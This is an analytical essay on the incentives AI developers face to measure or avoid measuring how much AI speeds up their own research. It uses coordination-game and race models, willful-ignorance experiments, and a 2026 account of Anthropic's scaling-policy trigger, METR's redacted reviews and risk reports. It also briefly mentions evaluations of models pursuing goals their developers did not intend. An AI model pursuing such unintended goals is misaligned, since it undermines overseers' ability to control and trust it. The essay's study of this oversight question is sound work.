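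Full publication creates a different problem. Suppose there are five developers, any result immediately becomes public, and all five slow down if it shows that θ is at least 0.5. A result is then worth 0.154 to each developer and 0.77 to the five together, so even a developer that bears the whole cost of 0.11 comes out ahead. But it would do better still if another developer measured instead. One developer measuring while four wait is an equilibrium, but the model doesn't determine which one measures. If they choose independently and all behave alike, each measures with a probability of only 8 percent, and there is a 66 percent chance that nobody does. If the cost, K, were 0.01 instead, each would measure about half the time, and the chance that nobody does would be 3 percent.

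A developer may be tempted to wait even when nobody publishes anything, because it can still watch what its rivals do. Liao and Szkup describe a two-period model by Dasgupta in which a player that delays sees an accurate extra signal but earns less if the risky action succeeds. A developer that waits to see whether others slow down faces a similar trade-off.

METR's headline estimate for Anthropic is public, so rivals seem more likely to free-ride on it to some extent than to stay ignorant purely because others do. It is less clear how much they can learn from it, because it describes one company's models and rests largely on redacted evidence.

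Public evidence can also produce multiple equilibria without leaks. Hellwig and colleagues compared ways of acquiring information and found that multiple equilibria arise particularly when players choose how much public information to observe. An industry-wide index of self-acceleration might have this effect. A developer has more reason to study the index closely if rivals base their decisions on it, so developers could all end up studying it or all ignoring it.

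### Choosing which question to ask

So far, developers have chosen only how much to measure. Their errors are equally large at every value of θ, as if a company cared just as much about telling an acceleration factor of 1.1 from 1.2 as about telling 1.9 from 2.0. In *Coordination with flexible information acquisition* (Yang, 2015), players can ask any question about the state, and the cost of an answer is proportional to how much it reduces entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty.

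A player that has only two possible actions needs only a yes-or-no answer, since paying for more detail would be a waste. The best question is whether the state has crossed the line at which the others will act. Yang (2012), in *Flexible Information Acquisition in Strategic Situations*, derives a formula for how a player with two actions should respond to each state. Applied to AI developers, it gives the probability of slowing at a given θ as

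p / (p + (1 − p)·e^(−g/κ))

where g is the gain from slowing instead of continuing, κ is the cost of a unit of information, and p is the developer's overall probability of slowing. The state matters only through g, which is −0.5 below the line and 0.5 above it when c = 0.5.

Suppose κ = 0.1 and developers expect a slowdown to take hold when θ is above 0.8. Each developer then slows about 97.5 percent of the time if θ is above 0.8 and 0.2 percent of the time if it is below, however close to 0.8 it is. A slowdown at that point needs only 20 percent of developers, so it takes hold exactly where they expected. If they had all expected it at 0.2, it would have taken hold there instead. With these numbers, any threshold between 0.01 and 0.99 can be an equilibrium.

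This coordinated ignorance is selective. Before subtracting the cost of information, a line at 0.2 is worth about 0.21 to each developer, while a line at 0.8 is worth only about 0.11. Yet if the industry has settled on 0.8, a developer has no use for a test of whether θ has passed 0.2, because nobody else would act on the answer. A familiar number, such as a doubling of the rate of progress, could become the line just because everyone expects everyone else to watch it.

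Yang also finds that this freedom lets players coordinate on the best joint outcome when information is easy to acquire, which they cannot do in the standard global game. They manage this by not gathering the details that would make them doubt what the others will do.

### Telling a factor of 1.9 from one of 2.1

With an entropy cost, the distance between states doesn't matter, so distinguishing a factor of 1.9 from 2.1 costs no more than distinguishing 1 from 3, if the two states in each pair are equally likely. Morris and Yang (2021), in *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice*, show that a single equilibrium returns as information becomes cheap if separating states that are very close together is impossible or expensive enough. With the payoffs of the baseline model, the threshold in that equilibrium is again θ* = c. The result also requires that the cost of a measurement does not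 jump when the line moves slightly.

A solved example in Morris and Yang (2016), in *Coordination and Continuous Choice*, shows why the other lines stop being equilibria. Players' chance of acting rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 around some point, with slope k. Suppose c = 0.5 and k = 4, so that developers' chance of slowing rises over a range of 0.25 in θ, or 0.5 in the acceleration factor. If they expect the slowdown to take hold at 0.8, they centre their responses there, and half of them slow when θ is exactly 0.8. But only 20 percent need to. The slowdown therefore takes hold earlier, at 0.74, where 26 percent slow and 26 percent are enough. Developers who foresee this move their line to 0.74, which brings the true threshold down to 0.69, and so on until it reaches 0.5. In general,

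new line = (k × old line + c)/(k + 1)

A line that starts below c moves up towards it in the same way. The line stays where developers first put it only when k is infinite, so that they can tell exactly which side of it they are on.

Players choose such a sharp answer only if a slightly blurred one wouldn't cost much less. In the example, a perfectly sharp answer costs 1 and an answer with slope k costs 1 − 1/k^γ, both multiplied by the general cost of information. If γ is below 1, blurring the answer slightly lowers the cost enough that players always do it, and there is a single equilibrium. If γ is 1 or more, they choose the sharp answer, and any line between 0 and 1 can be an equilibrium.

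Measurements of self-acceleration are blurred. On the scale used here, factors of 1.9 and 2.1 are 0.1 apart in θ. An assessment as precise as METR's would put the factor above 2 about 59 percent of the time if it were truly 2.1, and 41 percent of the time if it were truly 1.9. If half the error never shrinks, as assumed earlier, unlimited work would improve these figures only to 63 and 37 percent. Being right 95 percent of the time would take a precision of about 1,080, some 25 times the most that unlimited work could achieve. But an assessment with METR's precision would place a true factor of 3 or 1 on the correct side of 2 about 99 percent of the time. Because nearby states are far harder to tell apart than distant ones, Morris and Yang's model fits much better than Yang's.

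A developer could get a clear answer to a different question, such as whether its latest model has passed a given score on a particular test. If developers and governments treated that score as what matters, Yang's model would be relevant again, and the threshold could end up almost anywhere. But a model can pass the threshold while research goes no faster than before.

Morris and Yang's result is also consistent with the worked example. It describes what happens as the cost of information approaches zero, and in the example every developer measures anyway when K is below 0.079. Coordinated ignorance arises when measurement is expensive, and developers can't avoid it by choosing a different question if every useful question is expensive to answer.

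Having few developers may also help produce a single outcome. According to Morris and Yang, Denti finds that a single equilibrium can return even with entropy costs when a few players can investigate each other's information as well as the state. Frontier developers are closer to that case than to a large crowd.

Rigos (2022), in *Discontinuous and continuous stochastic choice and coordination in the lab*, compared blurred and sharp choices in a two-player investment game. A small change to the on-screen display led participants either to invest with a probability that rose gradually with the state or to switch abruptly at some point. With gradual responses, average behaviour matched the single equilibrium the theory predicts. With abrupt ones, the theory allows many equilibria, but the experiment found no sign of them, and average behaviour was closer to the best joint outcome. If this carries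 over to AI developers, a sharp line is less likely to leave them stuck at a bad threshold than Yang's model implies, and may even help them slow sooner.

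## Reasons to refuse free evidence, and reasons to seek it out

Coordinated ignorance requires measurement to be expensive. But a developer can get some evidence about self-acceleration almost for free, by adding up records it already has. *Deliberate ignorance* means refusing evidence that is free or nearly free.

A decision-maker with nobody else to worry about never loses by accepting free evidence, since it can always ignore the result. A developer that refuses must have some other concern, usually about how outsiders or its own staff will react to the result.

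### Results that bring duties

Suppose a safety policy or a law requires a company to delay its next model if its acceleration factor exceeds a trigger. The company thinks there is a 40 percent chance that an accurate measurement would exceed the trigger. The delay would lower the company's payoff by 10, and knowing the factor would raise it by 3 by improving other decisions, whatever the result. (The numbers in these examples are illustrative.) Measuring therefore has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4 and a gain of 3, so the company declines, even if the measurement is free.

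A company would measure only if it put its chance of being over the trigger below 30 percent. The companies most likely to be over the trigger therefore decline, and the results that appear come mostly from companies that expected to pass. Refusing is also a loss overall if a delay when the factor really is too high would spare everyone else harm worth more than 2.5.

The incentive to avoid measuring weakens if the company's own estimate can also trigger the delay. Suppose the delay applies whenever the company sees more than a one-in-three chance that it is over the threshold, unless a measurement shows otherwise. A company at 40 percent already faces the delay, so it loses 10 for certain if it doesn't measure. If it does measure, it is delayed only 40 percent of the time and still improves its other decisions, which leaves it 9 better off than if it hadn't measured. A stricter standard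 of proof helps less. If the delay applies only when the company thinks it is more likely than not over the threshold, a company at 40 percent still won't measure, although one at 60 percent would.

Outsiders can't see what the company expects, and the company may understate it. Under the one-in-three rule, though, even weak enforcement is enough to make the company measure. If q is the chance that somebody holds the company to its honest expectation, the company loses 10q by not measuring and 4 − 3 = 1 by measuring, so it measures as long as q is above 10 percent.

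A company that wrote the trigger itself can also rewrite it. If rewriting it after a bad result would mean a loss of 6 from reduced trust, the expected loss from measuring falls to 2.4, and the company measures. A trigger that is easy to change discourages measurement less, but it also constrains the company less once the result comes in. A company can also avoid setting off the trigger by collecting evidence that helps with decisions but isn't in the trigger's units. For example, it could study which research tasks its agents fail at without estimating the overall speedup factor.

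### What rivals could learn

Measurement may also produce results worth stealing. If it raises the chance of a damaging leak by 5 percentage points, and the leak would cause a loss of 80, the expected loss is again 4. Rivals can learn from a headline number that an approach works, though the number reveals much less than an explanation of why models are improving.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that even a proof of concept can intensify competition. Their example is nuclear fission. American scientists began concealing their results around 1940, once a bomb seemed realistic.

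This is a better reason to keep a measurement secret than to avoid making it. A company can restrict the result to a few people, or record the speedup factor without the explanation. It is a reason not to measure only if the company doubts that it can keep the secret.

### Ignorance as a commitment

A decision-maker may also distrust its own future choices. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, study a person who is tempted by something that may harm her later, and who can learn the size of the harm for free. Her preferences are inconsistent over time, so when the moment comes she will give in more readily than she would now like. They show that there can be equilibria in which she stops learning before she knows the answer, and that she is better off in any of these than if she learned everything.

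Something similar could happen in a company. Suppose the board plans a long period of testing before the next release. When the time comes, the managers in charge can skip the testing and gain 10 at once, but doing so causes later harm of either 12 or 36, with equal probability. The board gives gains and harm equal weight, but managers close to a deadline count later harm at half its size. If nobody knows how large the harm will be, the managers expect 24, count it as 12, and do the testing. If they learn that it is 12, they count it as 6 and skip the testing, which the board considers a net loss of 2. If they learn that it is 36, they still test, so the board prefers that nobody finds out the size of the harm beforehand.

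The example depends on the lower figure being above 10. If it were 5, uninformed managers would still run the test, but managers who knew the lower figure applied would skip it, and the board would agree with them. Staying uninformed would therefore waste 5 half the time.

People more often seem to use ignorance to indulge themselves. In the *Strategic Self-Ignorance* experiment, 58 percent of participants chose to ignore free information about the calories in a meal, and those at risk ate significantly more as a result.

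In principle, a developer could also stay ignorant to commit itself to continuing. If rivals can see that it has no evidence, and so can't easily be persuaded to slow, they have to plan on it continuing. This helps the developer only if rivals slow down in response, as they would if slowing were a strategic substitute. In the baseline model slowing is a strategic complement, so rivals would become less willing to slow, and the developer would be worse off.

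### Beliefs that people profit from

Many people at AI companies own shares in them and have built their careers there, which gives them a reason to avoid bad news. But they wouldn't necessarily want to believe that self-acceleration is weak, because a company is worth more if its models are good at research. The comfortable belief is that research is speeding up and the company has it under control. Staff who want to keep believing this have more reason to avoid evidence about oversight failures than evidence about speed.

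Economic models of groupthink explain how such a belief can take hold across a whole organisation. Suppose an employee suspects a problem that could cause her a loss of 10. If her colleagues would act on a warning, the loss would fall to 2, and she can bear to investigate. If they would ignore it, she could do little alone to reduce the loss, so she has more reason to look away too. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* notes that people find a biased belief much easier to maintain when all their peers share it. Employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" drew attention to an unwelcome possibility instead, but they were a small minority at each company.

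### Experiments on deliberate ignorance

The best-known experiment is in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Kuang, Dana and Weber, 2007). A participant chose between $6 and $5 for herself. In the basic version, she knew that taking $6 would leave another person with $1, while taking $5 would give that person $5. In the second version, a coin toss had decided whether the other person's payments were the same as before or swapped. If they were swapped, taking $6 was better for both. The participant could find out whether they were swapped by clicking a button, for free.

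Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, suspected that some people hadn't bothered to click. They repeated the experiment with paper folders, so that looking and not looking took the same effort, and made the choices anonymous even to the experimenters.

| | Kuang and colleagues | Larson and Capra |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the fair option when they knew the payments | 74% | 78% |
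| Declined to look when the payments were hidden | 44% | 53% |
| Chose the fair option when the payments were hidden and interests conflicted | 37% | 22% |

In both experiments, everyone who declined to look when interests conflicted took the $6. Only 27 people made these choices in the replication, but later work supports the result. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants and found that 40 percent avoided information they could easily have had. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically.

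Some of this may be inattention, a possibility Vu addresses in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists. When everyone knew the consequences, 55 percent chose altruistically, and the share was 7 points higher among people who had asked to know. If ignorance came only from distraction or confusion, the two groups should have behaved alike.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of what those who avoided the information would have done with it. The 60 percent who looked chose altruistically 62 percent of the time, so for the overall average to be 55 percent, the other 40 percent would have done so about 44 percent of the time if they had looked.

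How often people avoid information depends heavily on their circumstances. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports ignorance rates from 14 studies, ranging from 16 to 73 percent. People avoid information less when it costs less or when being fair costs them less, and more when they are short of time. In one experiment, ignorance fell sharply when participants had to choose actively whether to look, and fell further when they would see the information unless they opted out. A few people use ignorance to make themselves behave better, as in Carrillo and Mariotti's theory, but Grossman and Hua call this rare and fragile.

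### Would companies behave the same way?

*What's moral wiggle room?* (Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues, 2024) attributes the effect to fear of looking bad, a sense that social norms have loosened, and the wish to avoid guilt. A company doesn't feel guilt, although its executives may. It also has staff whose job is to produce figures, so its situation is closer to that of participants in the experiments who saw the information by default.

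In other ways, a company has more reason to stay ignorant than the participants did. The participants gave up $1 to provide someone else with $4, while a developer that slows could lose billions. Executives also know that regulators, courts or journalists may later ask what they knew, which could discourage them from commissioning a measurement or writing down the result. But if ignorance itself looks negligent, the prospect of being asked is a reason to measure.

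Without the free evidence, participants in the experiments also knew only the odds of a coin toss. A developer whose own engineers report every week that research is going faster can't credibly claim to know so little. The harm in the experiments fell on a stranger who had no say, whereas developers would themselves suffer from an AI disaster. The results show that many people turn down free evidence when it would oblige them to give something up, but we can't infer from the 40 percent figure how many companies would.

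### Reasons to measure and publish

The most ordinary reason to measure self-acceleration is to spend money well. The company in the earlier example split its time evenly between researchers' work and waiting for computing power, until AI made its researchers 1.85 times as fast. If it can now afford to speed up either part by 20 percent, speeding up the computing would save 8.3 percent of the original time, while speeding up the researchers would save only 4.5 percent. A company that hasn't noticed this change might hire more researchers even though buying chips would save more time.

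If a company has a research budget of $5 billion, spending it 1 percent better is worth $50 million a year. That alone could outweigh the expected cost of a trigger. In the trigger example, better decisions were worth 3, and the company would measure if they were worth more than 4. The company could try to study the bottlenecks without calculating the overall speedup, but once it has figures for all the parts, anyone on the staff can estimate the total.

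Investors and recruits also give a developer a reason to publish. Suppose investors know that every developer has measured its acceleration factor, think it could be anything from 1 to 3, and prefer a higher one. If nobody published, they would assume an average of 2, so developers with a factor above 2 would publish. Investors would then assume an average of 1.5 for the rest, so those above 1.5 would publish too, and so on until all but those with the lowest factor had published. Economists call this process unravelling. It stops if investors can't tell a developer with a poor result from one that never measured, so a developer that expects a low figure has a commercial reason to keep investors unsure whether it has measured.

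A high speedup factor pleases investors but also brings a trigger closer, so developers may prefer to publish impressive figures that no trigger refers to, such as the share of code written by AI. Anthropic's June 2026 figure for Claude was more than 80 percent, up from low single digits before early 2025. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company published the figure days after confidentially filing for a stock market listing, and investors had recently valued it at nearly $1 trillion.

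Anthropic gave a different reason for publishing. It used the figures to argue that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and loosely compared such an arrangement to nuclear missile treaties. Such evidence can be useful to a developer that wants everyone to slow. Suppose a government will press the whole industry to slow only if it considers strong self-acceleration more likely than not, and currently puts the chance at 30 percent. Without new evidence it will do nothing, but there is a 30 percent chance that an accurate public measurement would lead it to act. If the government started at 60 percent, it would intervene without new evidence, so a developer that opposed intervention would also want the measurement, which would have a 40 percent chance of changing the government's mind.

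This can also reverse the decision in the trigger example. If a published result above the trigger made rivals delay too, and their delay was worth more than 2.5 to the company, the company would choose to measure.

It is hard for a developer to persuade outsiders with figures that also help it sell shares. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's appeal was a genuine call to slow down, and that its code figures showed a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". Whatever a developer's motives, outsiders should find a high figure more convincing if publishing it has a downside for the developer, such as triggering a delay under its own policy, than if it attracts investors and creates no obligations.

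### Races in which knowledge adds danger

So far, refusing evidence has mostly looked harmful to everyone except the developer that refuses it. But in the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), ignorance makes everyone safer. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e measures enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

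Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en). If that value is above 1, teams choose s = 1.

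If each team knows its own capability, weak teams cut corners to compensate. If all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, where the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e (up to a maximum of 1). The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
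| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, but frontier developers don't have that option. Armstrong and colleagues defended assuming it in 2013 on the grounds that nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Companies that now release one working model after another know far more about their own capabilities, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns, which are almost the same when there are five teams.

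Another assumption of the model is that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this for two states racing to build a dangerous technology. In their version, the better performer is likelier to win but not certain to, and its advantage depends on a parameter m, the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning if m = 1 and a 98 percent chance if m = 20. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains little, and public information is safer than private information. In an example with high enmity, public information is riskier only when m is above 6. Even then the difference may be small. For the same enmity and range of capability, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, which describe a fully decisive race, give a risk of about 49 percent with either kind of information.

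Another of their changes makes the race more dangerous by letting the loser's technology cause a disaster too. Each side then bears only part of the consequences of its own caution and invests less in safety. When winner and loser matter equally and enmity is 0.9, safety in the no-information case can fall by up to 45 percent. This version fits frontier AI better, since several companies build and release powerful models.

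Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with historical races. The Soviet Union's public launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that it was narrowly behind and set off the space race. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals into a similar effort. But secrecy sped up the missile race. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, American officials believed they were far behind, and the United States built rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. These cases were chosen as illustrations, so they don't test the theory. Still, the missile case suggests that developers who exaggerate self-acceleration to impress investors may also convince rivals, who could race harder in response.

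Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to their position in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of players chose repeatedly between safe development and a riskier kind that moved them forward 1.5 times as fast. Players who were behind tended to take more risks, and those who were ahead took fewer. Players were also more likely to take a risk if their opponent had just taken one. The researchers found these patterns in exploratory analyses after their main hypotheses had failed. Every player could see the state of the race, so the experiment doesn't show whether hiding it would have helped.

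### When developers can respond to each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety once, so it can't use what it learns about rivals to reward restraint or punish a breach. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can advance together at a safe pace because each knows that the other will start racing if it breaks away. The arrangement fails if a firm can race in secret for too long. With the growth and discount rates from one of their examples and a constant rate of disaster whenever capabilities outrun safety, their formula gives the longest delay in detection that pacing can survive:

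| Rate of disaster | Longest delay (in the model's units of time) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing fails at any delay |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Pacing survives any delay |

Knowledge of rivals' positions is therefore most useful at intermediate levels of danger. But more transparency doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that are unsure whether their rival is rational or will never stop. When trust is moderate, learning somewhat faster that a rival has stopped can make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for confirmation than stop first. Only much faster news restores an equilibrium in which both stop early.

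Ignorance about rivals creates other dangers when the rivals are states. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles or planes, so two governments could each believe they would win a war. They offer no formal model, but they address a risk that Armstrong and colleagues leave out.

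These race models are about who is ahead, while θ is the strength of self-acceleration. Measuring one company's acceleration factor gives evidence about both. An evaluator could publish only an industry average, so that developers would learn about the common danger without being ranked. But with only five developers, each could use its own figure to work out the average of the other four.

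## What developers have done so far

A developer that wanted to avoid learning how much AI speeds up its own research would probably rely on weak evidence, such as small staff surveys, and set a threshold too vague to be clearly met. Any estimate it published would fall just below that threshold, and outsiders wouldn't see the data. A developer that was honestly unsure, or trying hard to find out, would invite outside evaluators, publish estimates with wide ranges and give warning before it was certain.

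Some behaviour fits both descriptions. A busy company may run a small survey because it has nothing better yet, and a company with excellent data may hide it from rivals. A company that publishes no figures may be withholding them, or it may never have collected any.

### Anthropic's trigger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, contains a trigger for automated AI research that the company can reach in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires that "we observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". Anthropic compares this progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest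 rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Anthropic must also find it "plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable to the automation of research" or engineering, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate, according to a footnote, means fitting two normal years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year a company trains with 3 times as much computing power and its methods become 3 times as efficient, so its "effective" scale grows 9-fold. At double the rate, the scale would grow 81-fold in a year. At 1.97 times the normal rate, it would grow about 76-fold.

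A company trying to avoid an answer probably wouldn't put a number like this in its policy. But Anthropic doesn't say how soon it must expect the doubling. If its progress was already 1.97 times as fast in July and still speeding up, one could argue that it expected a doubling then. The reference rate also leaves room for judgement, because a developer with few models can get a fast or slow rate depending on which past generations it picks.

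Reaching the trigger also has milder consequences than it once did. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic would have stopped training a model that reached a trigger unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026, partly because competitors might keep going anyway. Under the new policy, if Anthropic reaches the trigger, it plans ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports that at least one outside party reviews. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but commits to them only in some situations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This matches the preference in the baseline model to slow down if the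 others do.

The change gives developers less reason to avoid measurement. It also makes honest measurement less impressive than it would have been when a bad result could stop training.

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a change to this trigger since the February report. The revisions alone are poor evidence of why Anthropic made them. A developer getting close to a trigger might rewrite it to delay reaching it, but a developer learning how to measure something new would also have to rewrite its definitions.

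### The February survey

In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its other tests had become too easy to be informative, so most of the argument depended on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. One of the 16 had left a question unanswered, and Anthropic counted this as a negative answer.

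Anthropic had considered whether its models could fully automate research. In a review published in May, METR also criticised the argument for overlooking that AI could speed research up a great deal, and create some of the same danger, long before that. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6.

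The survey is what one would expect from a developer avoiding the question, and the counting error made the result look more reassuring. But Anthropic then gave METR non-public material and let it publish a review that called the evidence inadequate, which is harder to explain as avoidance. METR also expected Anthropic to correct the public version of the report. METR had recommended a bigger sample and more detailed answer options, and Anthropic's later staff poll did at least include far more people.

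### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering its models as of 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), AI had significantly sped up the company's internal research, but Anthropic didn't yet believe the research was going twice as fast.

The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

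Both versions can be accurate. If the error in Anthropic's estimate was as large as the error METR later described for its own, with a standard deviation of about 0.43, an estimate of 1.97 would leave a 47 percent chance that the true factor was above 2. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was too high would lower that chance, but not by enough to make a factor above 2 unlikely. The public learned that the best guess was below 2, but not that the odds were nearly even. Of everything Anthropic did in 2026, this omission looks the most like avoidance.

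This looks more like a failure to disclose than a failure to measure. Anthropic's policy requires it to share the full report with at least 200 employees. It also gave the private version to METR's evaluators, who had started work at the company on 12 August, two days before the report came out. METR publishes its findings, so giving it access suggests that Anthropic wasn't trying to conceal the less certain wording.

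Repeated estimates just below a limit are suspicious. Tax authorities, for example, look for unusually many incomes just under the point where a higher rate begins. One estimate from one company can't show such a pattern. People with no trigger to avoid also guessed low. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. They had less data than Anthropic, but their errors suggest that an estimate can be low without a hidden motive.

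In its assessment of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the company might already have reached the trigger, which METR calls an early warning. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not reached it, which critics leave out when they quote only the 1.97 figure.

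The policy gave Anthropic a reason to prefer a number below 2. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review when a risk report covers models that reach the trigger and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. By concluding that it had not reached the trigger, Anthropic avoided that duty for the August report. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has its own oversight role, could have requested a review anyway but had not done so. He thought it should next time. METR did review the relevant section, so Anthropic voluntarily accepted much of the outside scrutiny that the lower estimate would have let it avoid.

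Other parts of the report were unflattering. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, which it hadn't noticed at the time. It kept its risk rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because the best tests no longer distinguished between strong models.

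A few weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive described the situation much more urgently in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He made this statement in an essay calling for the industry to slow down, whereas the more reassuring one appeared where a factor of 2 would have triggered obligations. A developer that chose its words to suit its interests would behave like this. But Amodei was writing up to two and a half months after 15 July and had newer models to look at, so he may simply have had more evidence.

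### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR's assessment in the autumn is the clearest evidence against deliberate ignorance. Anthropic showed the evaluators metrics from several stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of the speedup, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa reports that this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not request or receive direct access to the unreleased models.

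Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to about 1.9. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models made that argument much harder to sustain. A developer that wanted outsiders to underestimate its progress could have given METR only the public models.

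It also let METR publish a wide range, 1.3 to 3, instead of a single figure. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included important intermediate measures, estimates of how quickly training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing what it had left out.

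Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, responded to the assessment on X. Brinsa, citing the Associated Press, reports that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions, wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions with the company's stated reason, that the redacted details could show other labs how to accelerate. He added that the details were commercially sensitive. METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

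One way to test Anthropic's explanation is to look at what it chooses not to redact. In October, METR published a separate review of the August report's section on misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic could have redacted any part of that review or stopped its publication, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company made no redactions. Evidence of misalignment can embarrass a company but is of limited use to a rival, while details of why research is speeding up could be very useful. The difference therefore supports Anthropic's explanation, but only modestly, because the October review was lightweight and the reviewers had seen nothing beyond the risk report.

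Even if the reason for the redactions is sincere, they prevent outsiders from interpreting the hidden evidence themselves, and a more detailed summary from METR could not fully solve that problem. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. A different group of experts might have drawn a different conclusion, but rivals and governments received only one team's interpretation, and that team was not unanimous.

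Anthropic also withdrew a planned check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety. In September Anthropic had chosen this division as one of three measures it would publish, so outsiders have the company's own figures without METR's verification. Lack of time could explain the withdrawal just as well as reluctance.

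METR also had potential conflicts of interest. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Depending on developers for access gives an evaluator some reason to be gentle, though METR's published doubts about the August wording suggest that it was still willing to criticise.

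Mowshowitz credited Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wished for fewer redactions. He also supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the rest. If lawmakers kept the evidence confidential, they could examine it without making it available to every competitor.

### Reaching the trigger on expectation

Anthropic was also describing its rate of progress to investors, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions of the company's prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the trigger.

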